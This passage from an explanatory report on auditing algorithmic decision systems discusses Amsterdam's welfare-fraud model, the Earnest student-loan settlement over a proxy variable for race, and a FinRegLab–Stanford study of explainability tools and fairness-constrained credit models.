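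The journalists also found a bias that the city had not looked for. The first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction for nationality made this difference larger. In November 2023, the city ended the project, which had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased.

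### How welfare records differ from purchases and text

Smart Check should have been easy to summarise readably because it has 15 named features, and facts such as assets and number of addresses apply to nearly every applicant. A summary of a model trained on page likes or purchases has to group thousands of mostly empty columns. The Amsterdam results give little reason to expect such a summary to reveal whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups of people than for others.

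Welfare records also have less reliable labels than many purchase records. A shop knows whether each customer bought the shoes, but a city learns whether an application was sound only if somebody investigates it, so its labels depend on whom it investigated in the past. Similarly, lenders never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

Some of Rotterdam's variables also measured behaviour less directly than a like, which records something a person did. These variables were caseworkers' opinions, some of them about a person's appearance. A rule based on such a variable may describe caseworkers' habits more than welfare recipients' behaviour, even if it matches the model perfectly.

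Some auditors cannot see the features a model uses. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes an investigation of a benefits model. The journalists received data broken down by characteristics such as sex, income and foreign background, but the agency refused to disclose the code or the input variables. With this access, an auditor can compare groups but cannot find out which features are responsible for a difference.

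### Earnest: a proxy in a readable scorecard

A regulator can demand documents that journalists would struggle to get. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations of unfair lending, though it denied breaking the law (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

The full settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes a scorecard for refinancing student loans that was simple enough to read. People had chosen its variables and their weights. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default on their loans. The Attorney General alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

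Anyone reading the scorecard could have seen that an applicant's score depended partly on how other students from their college had repaid their loans. A reader who knew that colleges differ in their racial make-up might then have suspected that this variable was a proxy for race. Finding out whether it actually penalised some groups more often requires comparing groups of applicants. The settlement does not give the size of the difference or explain how the Attorney General's office measured it. According to the Attorney General, Earnest had never tested its models for such effects.

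The Attorney General also objected to a rule that Earnest applied before using the model. Until June 2023, the company automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor green card holders (permanent residents). A summary of the model alone would leave out this rule, because applicants rejected under it never reached the model. An auditor therefore has to examine the whole decision process.

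Another allegation concerned a model for new student loans, which Earnest had designed at least partly to reproduce the decisions of the refinancing process. The model was similar to a surrogate, but it made real lending decisions, so if the refinancing process was unfair, high fidelity to it would have been a fault.

Earnest's explanations to rejected applicants were sometimes wrong as well. Employees picked the reasons for a rejection from a menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables that the models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. Applicants rejected partly because of their college could therefore have received a letter that did not mention the college.

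The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a variable for the rank of a person's college. Earnest must also adopt methods to ensure its models are interpretable and test them every year for unfair effects, so the Attorney General did not treat interpretability as a substitute for comparing groups. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* explains that in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability in various contexts. State action of this kind has become more important since then.

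### Can commercial tools find the features behind a disparity?

Many lenders buy explanation tools from other companies. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies, along with free ones such as SHAP and LIME. The research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford University ran the project together, and two of its leaders had also worked on *Unpacking the Black Box*. The tools were in commercial use, but the credit models they were tested on were not making decisions about real applicants. The researchers built four of the models for the study, and four of the companies supplied others trained on the same data.

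The models used American credit records from 2009 to 2017. The four models the researchers built themselves ranged from a logistic regression with more than 40 features to a neural network with several hundred. Nobody knew the true causes of the disparities between groups, so the researchers compared the features each tool selected with random features and with features closely correlated with the selected ones. In one test, they gave both groups the same distribution of the selected features and measured how much the disparity shrank.

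Some tools passed, because equalising their chosen features reduced the disparity considerably. Others did no better than choosing features at random. The difference between the best and worst tools was greater for complex models. Some tools could also identify features that accounted for much of the change in a model's predictions when the researchers applied the model to data from another period, which would help detect drift.

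Different tools often gave different reasons for the same decision. For each rejected applicant, each tool listed the four features most responsible. The table shows how many features two tools' lists shared on average, first for individual features and then after the researchers had grouped them.

| Features compared | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual features | 1.76 | 0.74 |
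| Grouped by type of credit product | 3.33 | 3.51 |
| Grouped by product and description | 2.46 | 1.31 |

Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement arises because tools pick different features from a closely related set, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 or 90 days late. This supports the use of metafeatures, but agreement was high only with broad groups, where two tools can match even if they pick quite different features of the same product. With narrower groups, the tools still differed on most of the reasons for the complex models' decisions.

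Finding the features did not lead to a fairer model. US lenders may have to replace a model if another would meet the same business need with less harm to a protected group, so the researchers asked the companies for alternatives. One measure of fairness was the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of the protected group / approval rate of everyone else

If a lender approves 60% of minority applicants and 80% of others, the ratio of the two approval rates is 0.75, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in a shorter paper also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, report that two of the proposals were to drop the features most responsible for the disparity. Dropping them hardly improved fairness and made predictions much less accurate, probably because other features carried similar information, as in the PreCoF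 results on income.

Automated searches worked better. The researchers' own method trained the model to do two things at once:

minimise prediction error + λ × disparity

When λ is zero, the disparity does not count. Raising λ gives the lender a series of models to choose from, each with a smaller disparity and usually somewhat less accuracy. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) notes that the most effective methods did not depend on first explaining how the model worked. They probably did better because they could adjust many features together instead of removing a few.

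The evaluation did not test whether a person would recognise a questionable feature, because the data provider had hidden the exact feature names. It therefore provides little evidence about faults that a reader might spot from a name, such as the use of a college's default rate. An automated search reduces only the disparities that someone includes in the formula. Amsterdam's correction also targeted a chosen disparity, and the city did not notice that the correction had made the model less fair to parents.
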